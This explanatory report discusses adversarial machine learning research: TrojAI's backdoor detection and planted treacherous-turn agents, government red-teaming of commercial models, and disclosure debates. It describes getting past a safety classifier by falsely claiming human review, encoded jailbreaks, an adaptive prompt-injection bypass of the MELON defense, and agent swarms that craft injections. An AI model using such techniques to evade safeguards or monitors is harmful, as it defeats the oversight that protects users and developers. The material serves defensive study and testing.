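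In January 2026 Emil Michael, the Pentagon's research chief, announced further measures to protect defense-funded research, including a shared database of security reviews, more spot checks and, where practicable, automated monitoring for foreign influence (Department of War, *The War Department Strengthens Measures to Protect DOW‑Funded Research*). In March the department updated its guide to reviewing proposals. The guide bars funded researchers from collaborating on fundamental research with organizations on any of 13 government lists, or using those organizations' equipment. The University of Illinois' *Department of Defense (DoW) Updated Risk Matrix* (2026) calls these changes more substantial than those of earlier years and says they took effect by May 8.

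Wei and colleagues' sticker attack, developed at Beihang University partly with Huawei's money, shows how the limits work. Both organizations are on the Commerce Department's Entity List, one of the 13 lists. An American professor with Navy money may read the paper, repeat the experiment and publish an improved version, but may not bring a Beihang researcher into the funded project. If the professor had written a paper with someone at Beihang in the past five years, the Pentagon would require steps to reduce the risk before funding a new proposal, but could not reject it because of the joint paper alone. Having once studied at Beihang does not count as an affiliation.

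The Pentagon later ordered 30 universities to review their foreign partnerships or risk losing federal money. They had to check whether sensitive or export-controlled research was exposed, end problematic partnerships and report by August 31, 2026, according to the Department of War. By October some had cut foreign research ties, Peck (2026) reported in *Academic institutions sever foreign research ties to comply with Pentagon order*. Attack researchers will probably write fewer joint papers with Chinese groups, which publish a good deal of the work in this field.

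### Britain and Germany

British export law exempts information in the public domain and "basic scientific research", which means work without a specific practical aim. The American category of fundamental research is broader because it includes applied research. A British group working on patches that hide vehicles could therefore have more trouble than an American one claiming an exemption for unpublished results, if those results are controlled at all.

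Britain also screens people before they start, through the Academic Technology Approval Scheme, which requires many foreign nationals to get a government certificate for postgraduate study or research in sensitive subjects, including computer science. Citizens of the United States, the European Union and several other countries are exempt. The scheme applies whether or not the military funds the work, while SABER's citizenship rules apply only to people on that program.

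Dozens of German universities have adopted "civil clauses" that commit them to research for peaceful purposes. A group at one of them might have to turn down military money for attack research, even if it would be free to publish the results. Bavaria, where fortiss has its offices, banned such clauses at its state universities in 2024.

Export rules in the European Union also exempt basic scientific research and public information, but governments have disagreed with scientists about what qualifies. In 2012 the Dutch government required the virologist Ron Fouchier to get an export license before publishing experiments that made bird flu spread between ferrets. He got the license and published the paper, but his institute challenged the requirement in court and lost in 2013. In 2015 an appeal court set that ruling aside on procedural grounds, without settling whether a government may require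 a license for a scientific paper.

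## What military and intelligence programs give back

Defense and intelligence agencies contribute to open research by releasing tools, as DARPA did with those from GARD, and by publishing test data and security advice. They also test commercial AI models and tell the developers what they found. Outside researchers can download a collection of test models and experiment on it, but they cannot check an accuracy figure from a secret test.

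### TrojAI and its test models

In 2019, IARPA, the intelligence agencies' research funder, announced Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI), a program on detecting backdoors, which it called trojans. The program started in 2020. IARPA's public page about it, *TrojAI*, gives the example of a model that sorts people into soldiers and civilians by their clothing, with a backdoor that makes it treat anyone wearing a military patch as a civilian.

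IARPA assumed that an agency receives a finished model from an outside supplier and never sees how the supplier trained it. The research teams it funded had to write software that inspects such a model and estimates the chance that it contains a backdoor. *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026) describes how NIST and three research laboratories tested that software. The testers trained 19,264 models, about half of them with backdoors. The models included image classifiers, malware detectors, game-playing agents and language models.

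For each round of the contest, NIST published a set of training models, which teams used to build detectors. The teams sent their detectors to NIST as sealed software packages, and NIST ran them offline on a second set of models that no team had seen. It posted the scores on a public leaderboard. In many rounds, NIST used a third set to check whether a team had tuned its detector to the second set through repeated submissions. Teams without IARPA funding could also enter.

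NIST withheld the test models partly because IARPA wanted detectors that work without human help, and a person can sometimes find a backdoor by studying a model's answers. The rounds also became harder. NIST published 1,000 training models for the first round in 2020 but only two for a 2024 round on language models.

### How well the detectors worked

The performers settled on two methods. One, weight analysis, looks for statistical oddities in a model's weights without running the model. It is fast and works best on small models, but in large ones the traces of a backdoor become too faint to stand out.

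Trigger inversion tries to reconstruct the trigger. In a simple version, let x be an ordinary input, c the class that an attacker might want and L the loss, and let λ set how much the size of the pattern matters. Then:

*choose the pattern p that minimizes the average of L(x + p, c) over many inputs x, plus λ × the size of p*

Pushing every input into one class usually takes a large pattern in a clean model, but a small one is enough in a model with a backdoor, because the attacker has already trained the model to respond to it. Defenders can search for this pattern much as attackers search for an adversarial example, using the same gradients.

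Trigger inversion also raises false alarms, because clean models learn accidental shortcuts, such as associating cows with grass, that a small pattern can exploit too. Reese and colleagues call these shortcuts natural trojans, and the teams had to develop ways to filter them out.

The main score was the chance that a detector rates a randomly chosen backdoored model as more suspicious than a randomly chosen clean one. Guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect detector scores 1.0. The table gives the best listed results for trigger inversion in six of the rounds.

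| Task | Round | Test models | Best score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Image classification | June 2020 | 100 | 0.91 |
| Judging the sentiment of a text | March 2021 | 504 | 0.95 |
| Image classification | February 2021 | 288 | 0.93 |
| Object detection | August 2022 | 144 | 0.96 |
| Spotting hostile network traffic | February 2024 | 48 | 0.71 |
| Language models | April 2024 | 12 | 1.00 |

The perfect score for language models comes from only 12 models. If half of them had backdoors, random guessing would rank them perfectly about once in 924 tries, so the score is unlikely to be luck. But the models were very similar, since the testers made them all from one public language model and each backdoor produced a fixed response to a fixed phrase.

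In a later experiment, researchers ran the best detectors of the four leading teams on language models that NIST had trained but left out of the contest because their backdoors worked less than 95% of the time. All four had scored 1.0 in the contest, but on these models their results varied widely and the worst was close to guessing. An attacker might well accept an unreliable backdoor, because it needs fewer poisoned examples and the attacker can often try the trigger more than once. The same experiment on an earlier round, in which models answered questions about a text, found a much smaller effect, with a median drop of less than 0.05.

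The testers also ran detectors from three rounds of image classification on models from the other rounds. Many that had done well in their own round did poorly on the others, although one team's later detectors did better across rounds. On the contest's help page, *Results*, NIST warns that leaderboard results "do not indicate general purpose trojan detection algorithm quality".

### Removing backdoors

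In 2022 IARPA extended the program to removing backdoors, because throwing away an expensive model is often impractical. The testers scored a repair by its fidelity. Let S be the share of attempts in which the trigger works and A the accuracy on ordinary inputs:

*fidelity = (S before − S after) / S before × (A after / A before)*

If a repair reduces the trigger's success rate from 100% to 10% and the model's accuracy from 90% to 81%, it has removed 90% of the trigger's success and kept 90% of the accuracy, so its fidelity is 0.9 × 0.9, or 0.81. In the image round, the best method, from the research institute SRI, scored at least 0.94, while deleting suspicious weights scored 0.52. SRI's method had learned from 288 networks that the testers had labeled as clean or compromised, and a buyer with one suspect model would not have such a collection. Reese and colleagues conclude that complete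 removal is still unsolved because a defender cannot be certain that nothing remains.

### What AI safety researchers can take from TrojAI

Some of the program's side experiments examined the treacherous turn, a concern in AI safety that a system will behave well until it can get away with behaving badly. The testers built game environments that rewarded such a turn and trained agents in them. No agent developed one on its own, but the testers could easily plant similar behavior by poisoning the training data. The lack of a natural case is weak reassurance, since the team tried only a limited set of simple environments.

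In another experiment, researchers looked for backdoors in the internal activity of 40 language models. For each backdoor, they trained a linear classifier to distinguish inputs that set it off from inputs that did not. The best classifiers had a mean score of 0.935, and the signal had usually appeared by about the fourth of the models' 32 layers. To train such a classifier, however, a defender needs examples of inputs that set off the backdoor, which a buyer would not have. The team also tried to find a backdoor without labeled examples, using a method that breaks a model's internal activity into separate features, but this failed on the one small model they tested.

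### Who used the test models

NIST kept the test models secret only as long as it needed to. Its page for a round on repairing language models, *mitigation-llm-instruct-oct2024*, now links to both the training and the test models. NIST also released models that it had trained but never used, and their catalog entry, *Trojan Detection Software Challenge*, includes a warning that they may be badly trained. According to the final report, there are 28,235 of these unused models, more than the contest used.

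According to Peraton's *Intelligence Community AI Cybersecurity Program Achieves 'Massive Scientific Impact'*, the program produced more than 150 academic publications, and the Alan Turing Institute in Britain used the test models to develop defenses. Peraton was one of the program's main contractors, so it had an interest in making it look good. Reese and colleagues, however, write that IARPA had hoped for more involvement from outside researchers than it got. Both accounts may be right, since researchers can use the data without entering the contest.

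Hardly any of this was ever secret. The testers made their own backdoors, largely with public data and methods from the open literature. The final report cites Poison Frogs as one of the field's foundational papers. Reese and colleagues report that tests of models from public repositories had found no coordinated backdoor attack on a widely used system. TrojAI therefore gave open researchers a large, well-labeled collection to work with, but little evidence about what real enemies do.

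### Guidance from the NSA

The National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts foreign communications and protects the US government's most sensitive networks, might know more about real enemies than civilian researchers do. Its Artificial Intelligence Security Center published its first guidance in April 2024 with partners including the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency. The guidance (NSA, 2024) is intended for defense companies and owners of national security systems who run AI that somebody else built.

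The center and other agencies followed it with *AI Data Security* (2025), an NSA guidance sheet marked for unrestricted sharing. ADMIN Magazine's *NSA Releases New Guidance for AI Data Security* lists the sheet's three main concerns as the data supply chain, poisoned data and data drift, in which the data a model receives in use gradually stops resembling its training data. The first of the sheet's ten recommendations is to check that data comes from trusted sources.

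Its most specific warning concerns large public datasets that consist of lists of web addresses. Someone can buy an expired address and replace the pictures or text there, so developers who download the dataset later will train on the replacement. Academic and company researchers had already published this attack in 2023. The recommendations are mostly standard security practice, such as encrypting data and recording where it came from.

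When the first guidance appeared, the agency's cybersecurity director said that the agency was well placed to offer "advanced threat analysis". Secret reports may have influenced which risks the agency stressed, and its attention to poisoned data may faintly suggest that it takes the threat seriously. The guidance is poor evidence of secret cases, though, because the same emphasis would make sense to anyone who had read the open literature.

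### MITRE ATLAS

MITRE, the nonprofit that supplied datasets for GARD, maintains a public catalog of attacks on AI called the Adversarial Threat Landscape for Artificial-Intelligence Systems (ATLAS). It began in 2020 as a joint project with Microsoft and other organizations. MITRE modeled it on ATT&CK, its widely used catalog of hacking techniques. ATLAS groups attack techniques by the attacker's goal at each stage, such as getting access to a model or avoiding detection.

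ATLAS also has case studies that show how attackers combine techniques. In one, two people in China used altered phones to feed prepared video into a face recognition check, got into a local government's tax system and collected about $77 million through fake invoices. In another, MITRE's own testers used a physical pattern to make a commercial face identification service mistake one person for another. ATLAS labels the first as an incident and the second as an exercise, so readers can tell criminal attacks from demonstrations.

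Most of the case studies come from news reports, research papers and companies' accounts of their own tests, so they were already public or became so with their authors' consent. In 2024 MITRE began letting companies report incidents privately and receive anonymized reports from others. These private reports can influence the catalog, but there is no public count of how many have.

### Government tests of commercial models

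Government testers also look for weaknesses in commercial language models, and some of these findings do come from work the public cannot see. In August 2024 Anthropic and OpenAI agreed to let the US AI Safety Institute, part of NIST, test their models before release. That October President Biden told the Energy Department and other agencies to run AI safety tests in classified settings, according to Axios' *Anthropic, feds test whether AI will share sensitive nuke info* (2024). The US institute became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in 2025. Its British counterpart, now called the AI Security Institute (AISI), also tests models before release and publishes free software for such tests.

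Anthropic's *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* reports that the company let the testers see the scores produced by its classifiers, separate models that watch conversations for dangerous content. An ordinary user learns only whether an answer was blocked, but a tester who sees the score can tell whether a small change to a prompt brought it closer to getting through. Wei and colleagues similarly used a face recognition system's confidence to decide where to put a sticker.

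The testers found that a prompt could get past one early classifier by falsely claiming that a human had already reviewed the content. They also built a jailbreak that encoded harmful exchanges to hide them, and Anthropic responded by redesigning part of its safeguards instead of only blocking that jailbreak. Other developers can use these general descriptions to look for the same weaknesses in their own systems, but they cannot repeat the tests because Anthropic did not publish the exact prompts.

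By late 2026 the US government was disclosing less about some of its testing. On August 3 the White House said it had finalized a voluntary framework for evaluating advanced models, which tests their hacking abilities (Stanciuc, 2026, *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models’ hacking powers*). It did not disclose the document, the measures or the date when companies would begin using it (Wang, 2026, *White House finalizes voluntary AI testing framework, keeps details under wraps*). The framework was still unpublished when CBS News later reported on it in *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026). Tucker (2026) points out in *The government's AI guardrails are taking shape behind closed doors* that the process could still influence how companies develop and use advanced AI.

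Other government testing is more open. In July NIST announced the AI Technology Evaluation, a platform that will grade models on exclusive data, similar to TrojAI's use of withheld test models (Kelley, 2026, *NIST unveils new AI evaluation platform*). In October the company Scale published DualChem, a benchmark meant to help agencies judge the risk of AI models in chemistry. FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* (2026) names Scale's government partner as CAISSI, apparently a new name for CAISI.

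### From a secret test to a nuclear filter

The clearest case of secret knowledge shaping a public product is a classifier that Anthropic built with the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), the part of the Energy Department responsible for nuclear weapons. Unlike the ordinary classification order, the Atomic Energy Act of 1954 can make nuclear weapons design information secret even if a private person works it out. A company that probed its own model for such knowledge could therefore produce secrets, and might not recognize them.

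From April 2024, NNSA staff spent a year attacking Claude models in a secure environment. They then wrote a list of risk indicators, which are signs that a conversation may be about building a weapon rather than about energy, medicine or policy. Anthropic says NNSA wrote the list at a classification level that allowed the agency to share it with the company. Anthropic's staff turned the list into a classifier, generated test prompts from examples NNSA had supplied, and sent the results to NNSA, which checked the labels. The two organizations repeated this until the classifier improved.

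The tests used more than 300 synthetic prompts instead of real conversations, according to FedScoop's *Anthropic developing a new tool to detect concerning AI talk*, because Anthropic had to protect its users' privacy. Each group of people received fewer details than the one before it.

| Material | Who has seen it |
|---|---|
| Secret findings from the attacks on Claude | NNSA |
| List of risk indicators | NNSA and Anthropic |
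| Test prompts with their labels | NNSA and Anthropic |
| Overall test results | Everyone |

A filter can therefore depend on a secret without containing it. For instance, if testers had learned that a certain combination of questions led a model toward a sensitive design step, they could tell the company to flag that combination without explaining what a weapons designer would gain from it.

Someone who sent the filter thousands of prompts and saw which ones it flagged could still map its boundary, a form of model extraction, and might infer which topics NNSA cares about. This is a reason to keep the filter and its scores private as well.

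Anthropic reports that the classifier caught 94.8% of the harmful prompts, raised no false alarms and was right about 96.2% of all prompts. The figures imply that most of the test prompts were harmful. If h is the harmful share, the errors are 5.2% of h and also 3.8% of the total:

*0.052 × h = 0.038, so h ≈ 0.73*

Only about 80 of the 300 prompts would then have been harmless. Even with no false alarms among those 80, the true false-alarm rate could be as high as 3.7% at the usual 95% confidence level. At that rate, 100,000 harmless conversations about nuclear topics would produce 3,700 false alarms, probably far more than the number of real attempts to get help with a weapon.

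The classifier raised false alarms when Anthropic began running it on a share of real conversations, flagging people who were discussing news from the Middle East. A second system that reviews several flagged conversations together recognized these as harmless. The classifier also caught Anthropic's own testers, who did not know it was running and were sending deliberately alarming prompts. Anthropic said it would share the approach with the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, so that other companies could build similar filters with NNSA. In a later announcement of wider work with the Energy Department, Anthropic lists the joint development among past projects, so it is unclear whether NNSA still updates the indicators.

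### When nobody outside can check the result

Axios' *Anthropic, DOE team up to spot dangerous nuclear chats* (2025) reported the classifier's 96% accuracy, but neither reporters nor independent researchers could test it. Outside testing exposed the weakness of defensive distillation, an earlier defense against adversarial examples. It stopped almost every attack in its developers' tests, but two outsiders broke it the following year because they could train their own copy and see how it worked. If the developers had published only their test results, the defense might have kept its reputation much longer.

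Secrecy also hides mistakes in tests. The nuclear classifier's false alarm rate looks less certain once a reader works out how few harmless prompts the test contained, and seeing the prompts might reveal other problems, such as harmful questions that were all worded alike. In TrojAI, researchers needed access to the detectors, the models and the rules that had excluded some of those models to find the weakness in the perfect detectors. Pre-publication review can also hide mistakes, on a smaller scale, if officials remove details that another group would need to repeat an experiment.

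Researchers also lose work they could build on. A published attack can become a test for new defenses, a tool in the Adversarial Robustness Toolbox, or the starting point for a better attack, but a private filter mainly helps the company that runs it and any others that get the same indicators. The Federation of American Scientists, a nonprofit, argues in *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) that people should not accept high-stakes AI outputs entirely on "institutional faith" when they could demand verifiable evidence.

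Defenders of these arrangements can reply that a filter catching most dangerous nuclear questions reduces the risk even if academics can't inspect it, and that publishing all the test prompts could give a weapons builder a list of useful questions. NNSA also has knowledge that no university could legally reproduce in the open. Without the secret tests, Anthropic would probably have relied on guesswork to build its filter.

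This reply is strong for nuclear weapons, where a fully public test could do harm and the alternative may be a worse filter, but it does not justify withholding everything. Anthropic could, for example, publish the harmless test prompts so that outsiders could check how often similar filters flag students and engineers. A second team of cleared scientists could repeat the harmful part of the test and report whether they got the same result.

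The reply is weaker for attacks on ordinary image classifiers, because universities can test those in the open and have a long record of finding flaws that the developers missed. Relying too much on an unchecked filter can also make people less safe. A company that trusts a 94.8% detection rate might release a more capable model than it otherwise would, and the rate might not hold against people trying to get past the filter.

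## The dispute over publishing attacks and taking defense money

Open publication lets outsiders find flaws in a defense, as they did with defensive distillation, but it also gives their attacks to anyone who wants to fool a neural network. Researchers disagree about whether this openness makes people safer, and about whether to take money from armed forces, which may want the same attacks for their own use.

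### Testing defenses with adaptive attacks

The main argument for publishing attacks is that developers who test a defense only against the attacks they know will overrate it. A harder test is an adaptive attack, which an attacker designs for a specific defense after studying how it works.

In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (2020), Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues examined thirteen defenses from the leading machine learning conferences and got past all of them. Almost all the developers had already tried adaptive attacks on their own defenses, which hardly anyone had done in 2017. In most cases, the defended network was no more accurate under attack than a baseline model.

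One of the defenses keeps only the largest values in each layer of a network and sets the rest to zero. A tiny change to the input can alter which values are largest, so the network's scores change abruptly and the gradient becomes useless. The adversarial examples still exist, and an attacker can find them without the gradient by trying many slightly different inputs and working out from the scores which way the loss rises on average.

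The attacks that worked were simpler than the ones the developers had tried, and used tools that were already public. Tramèr and colleagues blamed the way researchers write papers, usually presenting only the final attack and leaving out how they found it, so they described their whole process for each defense. They contacted all the developers before publishing, and every team that replied accepted that the attacks worked. They also released their code, and all thirteen teams of developers had published theirs or supplied it on request.

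Five years later, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025), in *The Attacker Moves Second*, found the same problem in defenses for language models. Some of these defenses are meant to stop jailbreaks by users, and others to stop prompt injection, in which a third party hides instructions in something the model reads for a user, such as an email. The researchers, several of whom worked at OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, wrote programs that proposed an attack, tried it, scored the result and used the score to improve the next attempt. They also held an online contest with more than 500 participants.

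They attacked twelve defenses, and the table shows six of them.

| Defense | How it works | Success rate of the adaptive attack |
|---|---|---|
| Spotlighting | Marks the text the model should trust | Above 95% |
| Prompt Sandwiching | Repeats the user's request after the untrusted text | Above 95% |
| MetaSecAlign | Trains the model on examples of prompt injection | 96% |
| Circuit Breakers | Trains the model on examples of jailbreaks | 100% |
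| PIGuard | Uses a second model to detect attacks | 71% |
| MELON | Runs the model twice and compares its actions | 76% to 95% |

On a standard set of fixed attacks, the success rate had been as low as 1% for the first two defenses and 2% for MetaSecAlign. Human attackers did better than the programs. On a selected subset of the tests, the contestants together succeeded every time, while the automated search succeeded 69% of the time.

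Other tests had similar results. According to *Beyond Pattern Matching* (2026), Zhan and colleagues got past eight defenses against prompt injection more than half the time. *Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models* (2026) describes more than 20,000 attempts to extract secrets from a model across nine setups. Every defense that relied on the model to protect itself eventually failed. The one defense that held, with no leaks in 15,000 attempts, was ordinary program code that checked each answer before the user received it. The filters that Nasr and colleagues beat were mostly models themselves. The program code's success may not carry over to other tasks, because checking an answer for a known secret is probably easier than judging whether an answer is dangerous.

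This evidence shows that defenses need adaptive testing, but a company could do such testing privately. *Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms* (Kurakin, Karande and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind report, describes what happens when researchers keep their attack programs private. By the fall of 2026, attacks carried over from a public contest succeeded against recent Gemini models and some Claude models less than 1% of the time. Most researchers with adaptive attack programs had not released them, for fear of misuse, so nobody else could run them against new models. Kurakin and colleagues found only one such program that they could reproduce, and it rarely worked. A developer could have concluded from these results that prompt injection was nearly solved.

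The researchers then built a stronger attacker, in which teams of AI agents search for a working attack, post notes on a shared board and copy each other's best attempts. They tried it in 100 invented situations. In one, a model is booking a tutoring session, and the attacker tries to make it record someone's vital signs instead. None of the models they tested was safe from the strongest version of the attacker, and three leading open-weight models resisted very poorly. The researchers had switched off the separate protections that Google puts around Gemini, so the Gemini results apply to the models themselves and not to the finished products.

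### Does secrecy protect a model?

In 1883 the cryptographer Auguste Kerckhoffs argued that a military cipher should stay secure even if the enemy learns how it works. Only the key, which is easy to change, should have to stay secret. Nasr and colleagues cite him to justify testing defenses against an attacker who knows their design.

Their results for MELON show how much protection a secret method can add. MELON lets the model handle the user's request, then runs the model again with a harmless request to summarize the same material. If the model takes the same action both times, the instruction probably came from the material, not the user. When the attack program had no information about the second run, it succeeded 76% of the time. When it was given the method, it told the model to ignore the hidden instructions if the model was only summarizing, and succeeded 95% of the time. RAND also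 found, in a test on small photographs, that hiding a model's weights, training data and design gave it little protection.

Kerckhoffs's principle is a weaker argument against keeping attacks secret. It concerns defenders whose protection depends on keeping their method secret. An army that hides an attack does not depend on that secrecy for protection, and may lose an advantage once the other side knows about the attack. The principle also allows secret keys, and an army could treat a model's weights as one. But the weights are inside every drone the enemy shoots down, and they are harder to replace than a cipher key, which a clerk can change in minutes.

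### Weaknesses that nobody can patch

People who favor restraint point out that ordinary software is much easier to repair, since a programmer can usually correct a few lines and send out an update. Lohn and Hoffman (2022), in *Securing AI*, a brief from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), give several reasons why this rarely works for a trained model. The winning image classifier in one robustness contest was trained on over a billion extra images. Its accuracy on ordinary pictures fell from 79% to 62%, and attacks still fooled it more than half the time. A fix can also make another attack easier. For example, a defense against patterns that hide tanks may help attackers make tanks appear where there are none.

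A published attack may work for years, including on systems the researchers never tested. Before publishing an automated jailbreak in 2023, researchers told the companies whose chatbots it affected, but nobody could have warned everyone who had built a product on a similar model.

Lohn and Hoffman accept most of this but want more disclosure. If the vendor cannot repair a model, its users still need to know about the flaw so that they can add a second sensor or stop relying on the model for certain decisions. Many models also adapt to their users, so a security team may need a working attack to find out whether its own copy is vulnerable. They cite British government policy as a bad fit for machine learning. Britain does not disclose flaws in software that is "vulnerable-by-design", on the grounds that fixing one of its many flaws brings no security benefit. If officials applied this reasoning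 to machine learning, they would not tell the owners of many vulnerable models about the flaws.

Lohn and Hoffman also thought that releasing attack code was less risky for machine learning than for ordinary software, because attacks on machine learning are unreliable. Their argument still applies to printed patterns, which often fail outdoors. It is weaker for language models, because a jailbreak is only text and an attacker can retry it many times.

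### Has a published attack caused harm?

Investigators don't appear to have publicly traced serious harm to any particular published attack on a machine learning model. The closest reports concern jailbreaks. According to AI Frontiers' *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It*, the terrorist group Boko Haram has reportedly trained members in jailbreaking to get help with weapons and explosives. The article doesn't link the training to any research paper, and people also share jailbreaks on social media.

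The lack of a known case is only modestly reassuring. Criminals have no reason to say which paper helped them, a fooled detector may leave no record of an attack, and companies do not usually publish their chatbot logs.

Secrecy has also led to harm. In 2017 the WannaCry malware spread through a flaw in Windows that the NSA had reportedly known about for years. The agency told Microsoft only after thieves had stolen its hacking tools, which they later put online. Microsoft had released a fix by then, but not for very old versions of Windows. Lohn and Hoffman note that Britain's National Health Service suffered badly because it still used one of them. Owners of machine learning models could be similarly exposed if a secret attack leaked and no fix existed.

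### Notice, permission and withheld prompts

Security researchers' standard compromise between secrecy and immediate publication is coordinated vulnerability disclosure, in which the researcher tells the vendor privately, gives it time to act and then publishes. *NLP Security and Ethics, in the Wild* (2025) recommends 60 to 90 days' notice for language technology and, for open models, trying to alert the developer or the website that hosts the weights. It also favors releasing code where appropriate, because criminals will take the time to rebuild an attack and overworked defenders often can't.

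Reporting an attack to the affected company before publishing it can work well. *No, of Course I Can!* (2025) describes an attack that uses harmless-looking training examples to remove a model's safety behavior when a customer retrains it. The researchers reported it to OpenAI in January 2025 and received a payment in February. OpenAI and Anthropic confirmed that they understood the problem and gave permission to publish. *XOXO* (2025) describes an attack on AI coding assistants. The researchers told GitHub in advance, and their later tests suggested that GitHub had fixed that particular attack. They considered the underlying weakness part of how such assistants work, so the fix probably did not remove it.

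Reporting attacks to developers can also break down. *Arbitrary Cipher Attacks Against Large Language Models Do Not Require Fine-Tuning* (2026) describes how to jailbreak commercial chatbots with coded messages. The researchers wrote to Anthropic's safety address in April and May 2026 and got no meaningful reply. They then emailed individual Anthropic researchers at addresses found on papers, and one promised to pass the report on. OpenAI's support staff thanked them and forwarded their findings to the responsible teams.

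Researchers also disagree about how much to publish. *ADVERSA* (2026), a study of how chatbots' safeguards hold up over long conversations, omits the successful prompts, which the researcher offered to share on request. The researcher did not notify the companies, because the general strategies were already public. *PAST2HARM* (2026), a jailbreak study covering three models, comes with code that others can rerun and proposes no defense. It argues that publishing a well-documented weakness quickly helps safety researchers more than publishing a fuller study six months later. Withholding prompts probably delays careless users more than skilled attackers, who can work from a description.

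Software security relies on Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures (CVE) numbers, public labels that let users check whether a known flaw affects them. Jailbreaks do not get these numbers, and the chip company NVIDIA argues that weaknesses in models almost never should, because all models share them and a number for one model would not help its users fix anything. This is a reasonable objection to assigning CVE numbers, but if all models share a weakness, more people need to hear about it. Microsoft, by contrast, rates the severity of reported attacks on its AI products, including attacks that manipulate a model's response to a single request.

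Several groups have proposed separate systems for reporting AI flaws. *Coordinated Disclosure for AI* (2024) proposes one that would cover any unexpected behavior outside a model's intended use and add a process for deciding which reports are valid. Stanford CRFM's *General-Purpose AI Needs Coordinated Flaw Reporting* (2025) recommends protection for researchers who act in good faith, rewards for reports, and a center that would send each report to every company affected. The MIT AI Risk Initiative's *AI Needs a Better Way to Report Flaws, So We Built One* (2026) presents a first version of such a tool, FLARE-AI, which 49 experts from 32 organizations helped develop. It delivers reports to only a few organizations so far.

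### The Vulnerabilities Equities Process

The US government also finds software flaws, and its Vulnerabilities Equities Process decides whether to tell the vendor or keep a flaw secret for spying and military operations. Under the process's 2017 charter, an agency that finds a flaw unknown to the public reports it to a secretariat at the NSA, which informs the other agencies involved. A board of agency representatives weighs how many people the flaw endangers against its value for intelligence, military and police work. If the board chooses disclosure, the government should normally tell the vendor within seven working days. The board reviews decisions to keep a flaw secret every year. The government disclosed 39 flaws through the process in 2023, according to the Office of the Director of National Intelligence, but did not reveal how many it kept secret.

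The charter does not mention machine learning, but it defines a vulnerability broadly, as a weakness in an information system or its components that someone could exploit, so it would cover an ordinary bug in the software that runs a model. It is much less clear whether it covers weaknesses in the model itself. The charter excludes the discovery that a system has no security features by design, and officials could put adversarial examples in that category. The policy also expects vendors to patch the flaws they learn about, as Lohn and Hoffman point out, but patches for models often do not exist. There is no public record of the government putting a model's weakness through the process, so in practice the process probably does not cover such weaknesses.

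Suppose a military team found a printed pattern that blinded an open object detector used in both drones and civilian security cameras. The detector's developers might be volunteers who could not fix it, and the camera owners would most need a warning. A process designed to notify the vendor would help the owners very little.

Most proposals for reform have been general. *Vulnerability Disclosure and Management for AI/ML Systems*, a Stanford working paper, argues that federal cybersecurity policies should explicitly cover weaknesses in AI. CSET's workshop report *Adversarial Machine Learning and Cybersecurity* recommends experimenting with extending existing security processes to AI. The Trump administration's AI plan of July 2025 asked federal agencies to prioritize sharing information about AI vulnerabilities with the private sector, according to Cybersecurity Dive. The plan also proposed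 a center for critical infrastructure operators to share warnings.

The White House's June 2026 executive order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, went further for ordinary software. It instructed the Treasury Department to form a clearinghouse with AI companies that would find software flaws and coordinate patches. The order does not address weaknesses in models or the equities process.

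In *After the Flood* (September 2026), Jason Healey and Daniel called for changes to the equities process because AI is about to uncover so many new software flaws. Those flaws are a separate problem from flaws in AI models. Companies now face similar choices. In December 2026, for example, Anthropic and OpenAI withheld details of weaknesses in widely used cryptography.

### Refusing or accepting defense money

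Some researchers refuse military funding on principle. The AI researcher Benjamin Kuipers explained his refusal in an essay, *Why Don't I Take Military Funding?* In 1978 the only agency interested in his research on how people navigate wanted to use it for cruise missiles. He switched to AI for medicine and built a career without military grants. In *The Moral Character of Cryptographic Work* (2015), the cryptographer Phillip Rogaway urged colleagues to think hard before taking such money, partly because he believed funders shape a field's values. Both arguments apply to research on attacking machine learning, though neither man was writing about it.

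Researchers who accept the money can answer that it pays for public knowledge, since anyone can read the papers, and that a defense agency that wants better defenses shares that interest with a hospital that buys an image classifier. The papers and tools described earlier partly support this argument. But it depends on the contract, and it fits GARD much better than SABER, which restricts publication.

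Refusing defense money does not keep a researcher's work from the military, since GARD's testers used published attacks regardless of who had funded them. Refusal can still affect which problems a researcher works on and whether military officials have a say in them. Keeping a method from every army would require leaving it unpublished, which would also keep it from everyone testing a civilian defense.

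Within companies, the argument has mostly been about supplying AI to the armed forces. In 2018 thousands of Google employees protested Project Maven, a Pentagon contract for analyzing drone video. Google let the contract lapse and promised not to build AI for weapons. It dropped that promise in February 2025, when two of its executives wrote that democracies should lead in developing AI. In July 2025 the Pentagon awarded contracts worth up to $200 million each to Google, Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI.

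In February 2026 the Pentagon pressed Anthropic to drop two limits on the use of its models, one on mass surveillance of Americans and the other on fully autonomous weapons. Anthropic refused, arguing among other things that current models were not reliable enough to control such weapons. President Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products, and the company sued. Hundreds of employees at Google and OpenAI signed a letter supporting the same limits. OpenAI reached its own agreement for classified work, which it said included similar limits.

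Anthropic's argument about reliability is also a reason to study attacks for the armed forces. If an enemy can easily mislead a model, the best evidence against giving it control of a weapon would come from tests like SABER's. Researchers who oppose autonomous weapons could therefore disagree about such work, with some seeing it as a way to expose unsafe weapons and others as help in making them dependable enough to use.

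### Attacks as protection from surveillance

*Politics of Adversarial Machine Learning* (Albert, Penney and colleagues, 2020) questions the assumption, made in most of this debate, that the attacker is the threat. When DARPA announced GARD in 2019, it declared that machine learning must be safe and "incapable of being deceived". The paper asks whom it should be safe from, since the people trying to deceive it could be protesters facing an authoritarian government's cameras, and a face recognition system cannot tell a masked protester from a masked bank robber.

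They give examples of attacks that could serve the public:

- Someone could use an attack that reveals which pictures a model learned from to find out whether a face recognition company had used their photograph, and then sue.
- A photographer could alter pictures of a protest before posting them, so that software would not recognize the people in them.
- Researchers could copy a lender's hidden model to check whether it treats applicants differently by race or gender.

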